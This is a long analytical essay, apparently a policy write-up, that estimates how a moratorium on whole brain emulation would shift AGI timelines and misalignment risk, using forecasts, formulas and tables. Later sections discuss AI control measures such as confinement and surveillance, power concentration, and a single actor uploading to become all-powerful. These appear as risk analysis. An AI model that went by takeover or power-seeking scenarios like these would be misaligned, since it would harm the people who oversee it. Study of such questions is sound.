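The memo's author uses the table of innovations to estimate neuroscience's share of progress in deep learning. The share is about 20% over the field's whole history, on a generous count, but nearer 5% over the past 15 years and negligible over the past five. A simple check that counts each weak connection as half gives similar numbers. It credits neuroscience with 4.5 of the 20 innovations, or a little over 20%, and one of the 13 since 2011, or about 8%.

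Spending gives another estimate of how much neuroscience contributes to AI. AI research costs $100–200 billion a year, and neuroscience that bears on computation costs about 2% as much, or $2–4 billion. The memo's author reasons that if neuroscience contributed far more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because neuroscientists publish their results. A company can use them without paying, and its rivals can use any results it does pay for. So a company could be right to spend nothing on neuroscience even if the research helps the whole industry.

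The memo estimates an average of 3%, with a range from 1% to 10%, but considers 0% the most likely single value. The average is higher because of a small chance that neuroscience will matter a lot.

The second factor uses a narrower definition of relevant neuroscience, with spending of $1–2 billion a year. An extra $100 million is 5–10% of that, with a central value of 7%. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high one is 4 days. If the second factor used the same $2–4 billion as the spending comparison, all of these figures would fall by half or more.

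The meaning of the 0.8 days is less clear. The memo's table labels the result "per year of AI timeline", which suggests a gain of 8 days if advanced AI were ten years away. But according to the text, the length of the timeline cancels out, so the gain would be 0.8 days in total, however far away AI is. The text is right for a single investment of $100 million.

To see why, let *T* be the number of years until advanced AI, *F* neuroscience's share of progress, *S* yearly spending on relevant neuroscience and *I* the investment. Over the whole period, neuroscience provides *F* × *T* years' worth of AI progress and costs *S* × *T*. The investment's share of that progress is:

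time saved = (*F* × *T*) × *I* / (*S* × *T*) = *F* × *I* / *S*

*T*, the number of years until AI, cancels out of the estimate. If AI is ten years away, neuroscience contributes 0.3 years of progress for about $14 billion, so $100 million buys 0.8 days of progress. If AI is 20 years away, both the progress and the cost double, so $100 million still buys 0.8 days.

The 7% is a length of time, because $100 million divided by $1.4 billion a year is 0.07 years. The confusion comes from treating it as a plain percentage. The investment pays for 26 days of the field's work, and if neuroscience is responsible for 3% of AI progress, AI gains 3% of 26 days, or about 0.8 days. The table's label would be correct if somebody spent $100 million every year. Each year's spending would then add another 0.8 days, and ten years of it would bring advanced AI forward by about 8 days.

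### What AI would lose under a restriction

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much a restriction would delay advanced AI. The yearly version applies because a restriction removes spending every year. If a moratorium stopped $100 million of emulation research a year and nothing replaced it, advanced AI would arrive about 18 hours later for each year the moratorium lasted.

But other work would replace some of what was lost. Much of the public money and many of the modellers would stay in permitted neuroscience, and AI developers can read the papers that field produces too. If half of the blocked money stayed in neuroscience that bears on computation, the loss would be about 9 hours a year.

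This assumes that a dollar of emulation research is as useful to AI as a dollar of other relevant neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen would rate emulation research higher because emulation researchers try to reproduce the processes that make brains intelligent. Schons, who supports emulation, lists borrowing nature's computational solutions as one of its purposes. Byrnes's view of connectomes suggests that brain-mapping research is less useful to AI. Nobody has measured the usefulness of either kind of research, so equal value is a reasonable starting point.

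The timeline-shift formula gives the direct effect of blocking the same sum. If the blocked budget employed 500 people, 75 of them would move into AI at the central diversion share, and advanced AI would arrive about 23 hours sooner.

The extra people give AI research a roughly fixed head start, even if their number grows along with the field, while the loss of spillovers grows every year as AI developers miss out on more findings from the blocked research. The number of years until advanced AI can therefore determine which effect is bigger.

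### Would AI arrive sooner or later?

The table combines the two effects for a moratorium that blocks $100 million a year. It assumes that half of the blocked money stays in relevant neuroscience and that the moratorium lasts until advanced AI arrives.

| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | AI 2 years away | AI 5 years away | AI 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 hours sooner | 23 hours sooner | 23 hours sooner |
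| 1% | 17 hours sooner | 8 hours sooner | 7 hours later |
| 3% | 5 hours sooner | 23 hours later | 3 days later |
| 10% | 38 hours later | 5 days later | 12 days later |

If advanced AI is five years away, the two effects cancel when neuroscience is responsible for about 1.5% of AI progress. That share is well within the range of reasonable estimates, so nobody can say with confidence whether a moratorium would make AI arrive sooner or later. Based on these figures, the difference would be at most about two weeks in either direction for a field of this size.

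Several of the assumptions could change the result. If former emulation researchers were only a quarter as productive as their new colleagues, the head start would shrink from 23 hours to about 6, and AI would arrive later in most of these cases. But neuroscience's share of progress will probably fall if spending on AI keeps doubling, so the loss in the ten-year column may be too high.

Findings about the brain can take years to improve AI, so if advanced AI is close, a moratorium would more likely bring it slightly sooner than delay it. The studies of the visual cortex that inspired convolutional networks began around 1960, nearly 30 years before the networks in the memo's table. AI developers could surely work faster now, especially with AI to read the literature for them. But if a finding still took five years to improve an AI system, and advanced AI were less than five years away, a moratorium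 that began today would deprive AI developers of almost no useful ideas in that time, while the people it moved into AI would start work within months.

The typical result can also differ from the average. The memo considers a case in which current methods stop improving and the missing idea lies in the brain. Suppose neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying such an idea, and the idea would bring advanced AI forward by five years. Most decades would then bring no gain, but the average gain would be one year per decade, equivalent to the 10% row of the table. The memo describes this estimate as generous.

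A moratorium that removed 3.5% of relevant neuroscience (half of the 7%) would reduce the 20% chance by 0.7 percentage points, if the chance of a breakthrough rises in proportion to spending. A 0.7% chance of losing five years is an average delay of about 13 days. But in the other 99.3% of cases, AI would lose no breakthrough and would arrive about 23 hours sooner.

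## Would emulation have come first without the restriction?

A restriction could also deprive the world of a future in which human emulation arrives before AGI. The more likely emulation was to come first without the restriction, the greater that loss would be.

Emulation counts as coming first if someone runs a working emulation of a human brain before anyone builds AGI. An emulated fly or mouse wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't do the work people want from AGI.

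### What a human emulation still needs

Researchers would have to scan a whole human brain finely enough to see every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and telling them apart takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Under the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain, 20 electron microscopes would run for five years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the same 20 microscopes would need 12,000 years.

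Expansion microscopy could be much faster. According to the memo that estimated what AI gains from brain research, about 16,000 light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. This assumes combining today's fastest optics with today's best tissue preparation, which nobody has done yet. More microscopes would shorten the scan, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks.

Scanning also destroys the brain. If researchers discovered afterwards that they had failed to label an important molecule, they would have to start again with another brain. They would almost certainly want to complete at least one mouse brain first, and probably several.

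A scan shows how a brain is wired, but modellers also need to know how its neurons behave. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, according to Schons. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 700 times as many measurements, and a human brain would take 860,000 times as many. Schons doesn't expect recordings on that scale to be possible in mammals in the near term. Researchers will therefore have to work out what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

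Learning is even harder to emulate. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. The microscopes that can resolve a synapse in detail need dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch a synapse change. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure what happens, but each batch takes one to three months to mature. An emulation built without the rules for how synapses change would have fixed connections, so it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

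Most of this work is slow for physical reasons. A company can rent more chips the same day, but spending more won't make neurons grow faster.

### When human emulation might arrive

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast, which depends on someone first producing a validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's. Schons thinks this could happen in three to eight years. If it does, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

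Schons calls these figures optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. The human emulation would also be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality.

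The human budget looks low even compared with Schons's own numbers. Scaling up from a mouse at current equipment prices, the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion. To bring that down to $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron, but proofreading a single rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. A complete emulation could cost tens of billions only if prices keep falling steeply for two decades.

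The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gives the same estimate of three to eight years for emulating a fly or zebrafish and says human emulation is probably a few decades away. This isn't independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, an investigator there, co-wrote the report that Schons's essay draws on.

Neuroscientists in general expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* reports a survey that asked 312 of them when the first worm, mouse and human would be emulated. Their median estimates for a 50% chance were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median estimate for a 10% chance of a human emulation was 2075.

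The surveyed neuroscientists don't expect anyone to emulate a worm with only 302 neurons until 2045, yet Schons thinks a fly emulation could be ready by 2034. This may be partly because worms are hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. Most of the respondents presumably don't work on emulation and may not know how far the price of brain mapping has fallen. Schons has studied those prices closely, but relied partly on conversations with people in the field and may share their optimism. The truth could easily lie between the two views.

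Mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers estimate that mapping a mouse's will take another 10 to 15, according to the MIT McGovern Institute. At that rate, the map alone would take most of the 2030s, leaving little time in the decade to build a working emulation from it.

### Older forecasts

The dates forecast twelve years ago were much the same. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for human emulation. In each one, emulation arrived once the project could afford enough computing power, a whole brain could be scanned, and neuroscience had advanced enough to turn the scan into a running model. Sandberg drew the computing budget at random from between $1 million and $1 billion, and assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the following 30 years.

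Of the scenarios in which emulation ever arrived, half had it before 2064, a quarter by 2053 and only 2.4% before 2040. An earlier version with different data on computer prices gave a median of 2059 and a 10% chance before 2040. In Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs would soon stop falling. If costs kept falling, emulation would tend to arrive earlier.

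Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflected his own guesses, and one of them now looks wrong. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the scenarios and scanning in only 8%, but researchers today have enough chips for small brains and far too little data. The model is still useful as a record of what a well-informed supporter expected before the machine learning boom, including that emulation before 2040 was very unlikely.

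Once AI began to advance quickly, some researchers hoped to speed up emulation so that it could still come first. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of thirty of them in Oxfordshire in May 2023. The organisers thought the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close and a concerted effort could bring emulation much sooner. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse could take less than a year and cost under $100 million.

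Three and a half of those five years have passed, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain or mounted a concerted effort on anything near the necessary scale. The workshop's three winning projects received development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

### When AGI might arrive

The forecasts most favourable to emulation come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates overlap with Schons's date of the late 2040s, so on this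 view emulation would have a chance of coming first.

One good reason to expect AGI earlier than that is that the panel's definition is demanding. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that could transform the world might fall short of this standard in a few professions.

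The panel has also underestimated near-term progress. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models, so most of the progress that experts expected by December had happened by early May. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more generally. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

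Forecasters who follow AI companies closely give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group judged in its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. One of its more cautious forecasters gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

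AGI would come later than the quoted dates, because an automated coder is not yet AGI and these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. But even if AGI came ten years after an automated coder built in 2030, it would still come well before a human emulation.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives the boldest date for AGI, 2027, which is also the hardest to check. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report makes this prediction without defining AGI. Of the report's ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five were partly right and three were wrong. Because nobody knows how to score the 2027 prediction, it adds little to the case for early AGI, which doesn't depend on it.

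### Which kind of mind comes first

Caviola and Saad asked their 67 respondents what kind of system would be the first digital mind, which sounds very similar to the question here. The median probability was 50% for machine learning, 15% for brain simulations (the mean was 18%), and 10% for other kinds of system, such as chips designed to work like neurons. The median probability that nobody ever creates a digital mind was 20%.

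The 15% is the chance that the first conscious digital mind is a brain simulation, not the chance that emulation arrives before AGI. Suppose a company builds an AGI in 2032 that never has any experiences, and somebody emulates a human brain in 2080. The first digital mind would then be the brain simulation, even though AGI arrived 48 years earlier.

The median respondent in the same survey gave a 27.5% chance that the first digital mind would exist before AGI. If the type of mind and its timing were unrelated, the chance that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation and precede AGI would be roughly 15% of 27.5%, or about 4%.

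The 4% estimate is probably too high. Several respondents expected digital minds to come after AGI because emulation would take so long, and one thought emulation could come first only if governments coordinated a pause on AI. Others pointed out that nearly all the investment was going into machine learning, or that past simulation projects such as the Human Brain Project had failed to reach their goals. Respondents also answered in February and March 2025, before much of the progress that made other forecasters shorten their AI timelines. However, the 4% leaves out futures in which a conscious machine-learning system comes first, a human emulation second and AGI third.

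### Could AI bring emulation forward?

The best argument for thinking emulation was more likely to come first is that AI keeps removing its worst bottlenecks. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people, which is more than any project could fund. Google's PATHFINDER has already made the work far cheaper, and many people in the field expect software to do nearly all of it soon.

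Other methods make neurons easier for software to trace. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, barcodes neurons with different combinations of proteins. When researchers stain the tissue, neighbouring cells show up in different colours, and an algorithm can follow each one through thousands of images. McIntyre suggested in 2023 that transformers could learn the structural "language" of the brain much as they had learned human language. If he is right, AI might also predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, so nobody would need to record all 86 billion neurons. Forecasts based on the past cost of brain mapping could then be decades too late.

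Schons accepts that AI will greatly speed up some steps but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much. Emulation involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on handling tissue and on skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. Even if proofreading took no time, the microscopes would still limit how fast the project could go.

The other reply is that the same progress brings AGI closer. The late 2040s are a little over 20 years away. Even if AI eliminated two thirds of that time, which would be remarkable for a project with so much laboratory work, human emulation would arrive in about 2034. AI that could do that much for neuroscience would help AI research even more, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. AI tools could therefore bring emulation forward by more than a decade and still leave it further behind AGI.

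Emulation might not arrive quickly even after AGI. According to the memo, the gap would be at least about a year. AGI could take over the programming and analysis, but working out how neurons change would still take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on a mouse 2 to 4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain another 2 to 4. The total is 7 to 20 months, assuming that hardly anything goes wrong and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. If this is even roughly right, AI slightly weaker than AGI would need longer, so emulation would come first only if AI stayed just below AGI for several years.

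### How likely is it that emulation comes first?

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on AI timelines. For each period up to 2100, it multiplies the chance that human emulation arrives in that period by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, then adds the results.

For slow AI timelines, the expert panel's answers imply a 60% chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2050 and a 20% chance in 2100, and about 35% is a reasonable figure for 2075. For fast timelines, the assumed chances are 10% in 2050, 5% in 2075 and 3% in 2100, which leaves some room for a long stall or a pause. The optimistic emulation dates below follow Schons and assume a 10% chance of human emulation by 2050, 30% by 2075 and 50% by 2100. The pessimistic dates follow the survey of neuroscientists and assume almost no chance by 2050, 10% by 2075 and about 30% by 2100.

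| | Optimistic emulation dates | Pessimistic emulation dates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI timelines | 21% | 10% |
| Fast AI timelines | 3% | 2% |

The top row deserves little weight because slow forecasts have done badly recently. If it gets one tenth of the weight, the overall chance that emulation would have come first is about 5% with the optimistic emulation dates and 2% with the pessimistic ones.

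Those figures still somewhat overstate emulation's chances. The calculation treats the two technologies as independent, but if AI stalled, the tools that are making brain mapping cheaper would probably stall too. A stall could also push investors towards emulation, which might partly offset this effect. A more serious problem is that the first convincing emulation might have fixed connections and stay coherent only for minutes. An emulation that could offer a real alternative to de novo AI would take longer to build.

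Emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that a biologically realistic emulation that could learn would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour each. At that price, a laboratory could announce the first human emulation years before anyone could afford to run many of them.

If these problems halve the chance, it falls to between 1% and 2.5%. Somebody who is nearly certain of AGI by the mid-2030s could reasonably estimate 0.5%, and somebody who trusts Schons's dates and expects AI to slow down could estimate 5%. With no restriction on emulation, the chance that it comes before AGI is probably between 0.5% and 5%, and 2% is a fair estimate. Most of that 2% comes from futures in which nobody has built AGI by 2050. A ban that ended in 2050, as Metzinger's would, might delay emulation in those futures without preventing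 it from coming first.

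## What would the shift do to the risk of misaligned AI?

Restricting emulation could raise the risk of misaligned AI by making advanced AI arrive sooner or by removing a safer alternative. The earlier arrival matters only if a little extra time would reduce the risk. Whether emulation is a safer alternative depends on whether an emulated human is easier to trust than a machine that learned from data.

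### What a year of delay is worth

People who want to slow AI down usually measure the delay in years. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts of an automated coder were discussed earlier, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. He and five co-authors want its development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

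Hardly anyone has put a number on the value of that time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes how little research addresses the question. The most useful starting point is a formula from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives the chance of catastrophe if someone launches AGI after *t* years:

risk = *p* × e^(−*kt*)

Here *p* is the risk of launching immediately. If safety work removes a fraction *s* of the remaining risk each year, then *k* = −ln(1 − *s*). Over a short period, the risk falls by about *p* × *k* × the length of the period in years. Bostrom doesn't commit to a value of *p* and tries values from 1% to 99%.

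Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Then *k* is 0.105, and the risk falls by 2.1 percentage points a year at first. The central estimate of the timeline shift was 13 hours, or 0.00148 years. The moratorium would therefore raise misalignment risk by about 0.003 percentage points (0.2 × 0.105 × 0.00148 ≈ 0.00003).

The table repeats the calculation for other values. The 27-day column uses the largest shift that seemed possible if newcomers had average productivity. In the bottom row, two years of safety work would halve the risk.

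| Starting risk | Share removed each year | Value of a year's delay | Cost of losing 13 hours | Cost of losing 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05 points | 0.00007 points | 0.004 points |
| 20% | 10% | 2.1 points | 0.003 points | 0.16 points |
| 30% | 29% | 10 points | 0.015 points | 0.8 points |

The value of a year's delay varies by a factor of 200 between the top and bottom rows, far more than most people's estimates of the danger vary. Delay is worth most to people who think the problem is serious and that researchers are solving it. Somebody who thinks AI is very dangerous but that safety research is making no progress should care little about a short delay.

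It also matters when the time is lost. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. A month's pause soon after AGI arrives would be worth much more than a month's pause now.

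Displaced emulation researchers would bring AGI forward by 13 hours, and everything after it would also happen 13 hours sooner, so they would shorten only the less valuable period before AGI. Safety researchers would get each new model to study 13 hours sooner too. If they learn mainly by working with the latest models, they would lose almost nothing, and the estimate of 0.003 points is too high.

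### Could a delay make things worse?

Waiting for AI means living longer with other dangers that safe AI might remove. A model of this trade-off published by the charity evaluator GiveWell spreads other extinction risks evenly from 2015 to 2100 and assumes they become negligible once someone develops advanced AI safely. If those risks add up to 10% over the 85 years (a figure chosen here for illustration), each year of waiting adds about 0.12 percentage points of extinction risk. That would cancel about a twentieth of the 2.1 points gained from a year of safety work, but it is more than twice the gain in the top row of the table.

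Bostrom makes a different case for speed, which counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 92,000 every 13 hours, and aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. A 0.003-percentage-point increase in the risk of human extinction is equivalent to about 250,000 expected deaths, so even on this view the earlier arrival would do more harm than good, but not by much. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait about eight months before launching AGI. Many people who worry about extinction think most of the loss would be future generations, which this case leaves out.

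Bostrom also lists ways a deliberate pause could backfire. Governments might drive AI development underground or into the military, or chips might pile up during the pause and make the eventual jump in AI more abrupt. Few of these risks apply when AI companies hire 40 fewer neuroscientists without a deliberate pause.

One of them does apply to the restriction itself. If governments pause a technology too early, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A moratorium on emulating flies could conceivably discredit a later pause on AI, or it could set a useful precedent, and nobody knows which. If a well-timed pause on AI would cut misalignment risk by 10 percentage points, making that pause one percentage point more or less likely would change the risk by 0.1 points, over 30 times the effect of the 13 hours.

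### Would an emulated human be safer?

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, gives three reasons emulations might be safer than other AI. People already know a good deal about how human minds perform. An emulation would inherit human values. The transition to superhuman intelligence might also be slower, perhaps because emulations would be faster or more numerous than people without being much cleverer.

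80,000 Hours adds that emulation would give governments more warning, because researchers will almost certainly emulate a worm before they emulate a person.

Benson-Tilsen argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that the research will mostly help AI companies, but still thinks the dangers of true emulations would probably be worth accepting, given the danger from AGI.

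The argument from human values is the most appealing, but it depends on how accurately the emulation copies the brain. *Superintelligence 27* points out that preserving someone's values might take higher fidelity than making an emulation that can do useful work. If so, a company could have a productive emulation years before it had one that kept the person's values, and would be under commercial pressure to use the earlier one.

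Small errors in an emulation could greatly change how it thinks and behaves. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing one amino acid in one protein measurably affects how people think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the memo that estimated what AI gains from neuroscience, infers from such cases that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change would gradually diverge from the original person, much as someone might change after years on a drug. In the worst case, the emulation might be effectively drunk or insane.

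The first human emulation might not be a copy of a particular person. In Bradley and Saad's story, a company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first. She needs the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her thoughts resemble those of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before she can think clearly. Engineers adjust her by trial and error throughout. The story is fiction, but Schons also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain. Engineers would partly shape the character of an emulation made this way, as they do with a language model.

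Bradley and Saad use a hypothetical emulation, Emma, to show that emulations would need aligning too, and that the usual methods (confinement, surveillance, changing the system's goals) could seriously wrong a being with interests of its own. People who support a restriction to prevent suffering therefore have a reason to be wary of relying on emulation for safety.

A perfect copy of a human brain could still be dangerous. Human beings can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours points out, and their motives might not survive the move to a strange digital environment. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which the neuroscientist Randal Koene suggested that a single bad actor could upload themselves and become all-powerful. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety organisations, worried about emulations that are very capable but not quite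 human. Competition would reward removing part of an emulation's humanity if that gave it an advantage.

The memo's author also doubts that people would understand an emulation better than a language model, because developers can see more of a language model's internal states and will have spent far more effort on testing and aligning it. This seems a little too confident. Developers can see every number inside a model without knowing what its goals are, and psychologists have studied people for much longer than anyone has studied language models. But that research helps only while the emulation remains an ordinary person, and becomes a poor guide once someone speeds the emulation up, edits it or makes it more intelligent.

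A faithful, unmodified emulation of a well-chosen person would probably be safer than an equally capable AI built from scratch. But the first emulations are unlikely to be that faithful, and their owners would have reasons to modify them.

### Scanning first or understanding first

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) mainly concludes that the danger of emulation may depend on the order in which researchers solve its problems. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Society would have time to adjust if the first emulations ran slowly and each needed a large data centre, but if chips were already cheap, a company could go from one emulation to a million almost overnight.

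Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer. The first emulations would then be copies of many different people, making it harder for any one person's copies to dominate.

A restriction could affect the two conditions in opposite ways. A ban on running emulations would allow scanning to continue, so many scans might be ready to use when the ban ended. But chips would also have improved, so emulations would spread faster than without the ban. Eckersley and Sandberg are more confident about the advantage of slow chips than about the advantage of having many scans, so a temporary ban would probably make emulation itself somewhat more dangerous. A moratorium on all dedicated work would also delay the scans, so it would have the same drawback without the possible benefit.

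Computer security also matters. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer still, if computer owners can reliably stop others from stealing processing time. If theft is easy, they think emulation could destabilise international politics and openness might make matters worse. They tentatively favour open research. They wrote before AI agents became good at finding security flaws, a development that makes it harder to be sure defenders will have the advantage.

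### What it would cost to run one

Even a trustworthy emulation would help only if people could afford to use it. The memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The limit is memory, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse. The memo puts this data at 3–5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so its lower chip counts must assume that the data can be compressed.

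With enough effort, an emulation might run at up to five times human speed. At the central price of $40,000 an hour to run one, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on the emulation's speed. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 that the memo assumes for a senior knowledge worker. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If emulations got 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, there would be about 20 emulations.

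Twenty emulated people would not change the course of AI safety, and cheaper copies might not be much better. Engineers could train a small neural network to imitate an emulation, but according to the memo, it is doubtful that the network would still think like the original over months or years, and that lasting similarity is the main reason to want an emulation.

However, these are today's prices, and emulation is most likely to come before AGI if nobody has built AGI by 2050. If computing became 20% cheaper every year until then, $40,000 an hour would fall to about $190, roughly the price of the knowledge worker. High running costs are therefore a good reason to think emulation won't matter if AGI arrives in the 2030s, but a weak one if AGI still hasn't arrived by 2050.

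### A second transition

If emulation came first, someone would probably still build de novo AI later, because engineers can make an AI without the inefficiencies that an emulation copies from the biological brain. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, which 80,000 Hours warns could make the total risk higher.

The total is easy to write down. If emulations have a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe, and de novo AI has a chance *b* of causing one afterwards, then:

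total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose de novo AI carries a 10% risk if it comes first, and emulations carry a 2% risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from de novo AI to below about 8%. If emulations don't reduce that later risk, the total risk is 11.8%, compared with 10% without emulations.

*Superintelligence 27* describes several ways emulations could reduce the risk from de novo AI. They would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of de novo AI would be less of a shock. They could probably control a new AI more easily than humans could, because they would be closer to it in speed and ability. And the group that first developed emulations might gain a large enough lead to build de novo AI slowly.

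That last advantage requires a great concentration of power, which is what worried Koene. The first two require many emulations, and how many there are depends on their price. According to the summary, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the two transitions together is unclear.

Competition makes a long gap between the transitions unlikely. According to the memo, gradually turning emulations into an aligned superintelligence would require a global moratorium on improving de novo AI in the meantime. At Koene's workshop, Tallinn said that using emulation to keep up with AI would be like helping horses keep up with cars.

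### The cost of losing the alternative

The rule's effect through this route is the product of three numbers:

added risk = chance that emulation comes first × share of that chance the rule removes × difference in risk between the two paths

The previous estimate of the chance that emulation comes first was 2%. A permanent worldwide ban would remove nearly all of that chance. A moratorium until 2050 would remove less, because researchers could resume work afterwards and would have much better brain maps by then. A rule in one country would remove even less. A reasonable central estimate is that a restriction would halve the chance, from 2% to 1%.

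The difference in risk depends partly on how dangerous de novo AI would be in the futures where emulation had a chance. That risk is probably lower than 20%. If it were 20% in 2032 and safety work removed a tenth of what remained each year, it would fall to 3% by 2050. Safety research might not keep up that pace, because the easy problems would already be solved and, if AI had stalled, there would be no better models to study. The table therefore uses 10%.

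| What emulations do | Risk from emulations | Later risk from de novo AI | Total risk | Risk the rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make de novo AI much safer | 1% | 3% | 4.0% | 0.06 points |
| Make de novo AI somewhat safer | 2% | 6% | 7.9% | 0.02 points |
| Change nothing | 0% | 10% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Cause serious harm and don't help | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | −0.045 points |

In the bottom row, the rule reduces risk because the emulation it prevents would be dangerous. If the first and last rows each have a 15% chance and the middle two each have a 35% chance, developing emulation first is about one percentage point safer on average. The rule then adds 0.01 percentage points to misalignment risk, or 1 in 10,000. Those weights are guesses, and a slightly more pessimistic view of emulation would bring that average advantage to zero or below.

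This is still about three times the 0.003 percentage points from AI arriving 13 hours earlier. Losing the chance that emulation comes first matters more than AI arriving earlier if having emulation first is at least 0.3 percentage points safer, which is a low threshold for anyone who thinks emulations would help at all.

The result depends most on the difference in risk, which can change its sign as well as its size. The chance that emulation comes first matters almost as much. Someone who puts that chance at 0.5%, because they think AGI will almost certainly arrive by the mid-2030s, would get 0.0025 points, slightly less than the risk added by the 13 hours. Someone who puts it at 5%, expects the rule to eliminate that chance and believes that emulations would make de novo AI much safer would get 0.3 points, about 100 times the risk added by the 13 hours.

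### Emulation after AGI

Emulation might also be useful soon after powerful AI arrives, if governments or companies stop there and look for a safe way to continue. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a cautious AI company, includes emulation as an alternative to handing control to AI systems. Emulated people could think at AI speeds, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on work that is hard to check. The plan gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years after powerful AI arrives and cost perhaps trillions of dollars. It describes the effort as almost hopeless without government backing.

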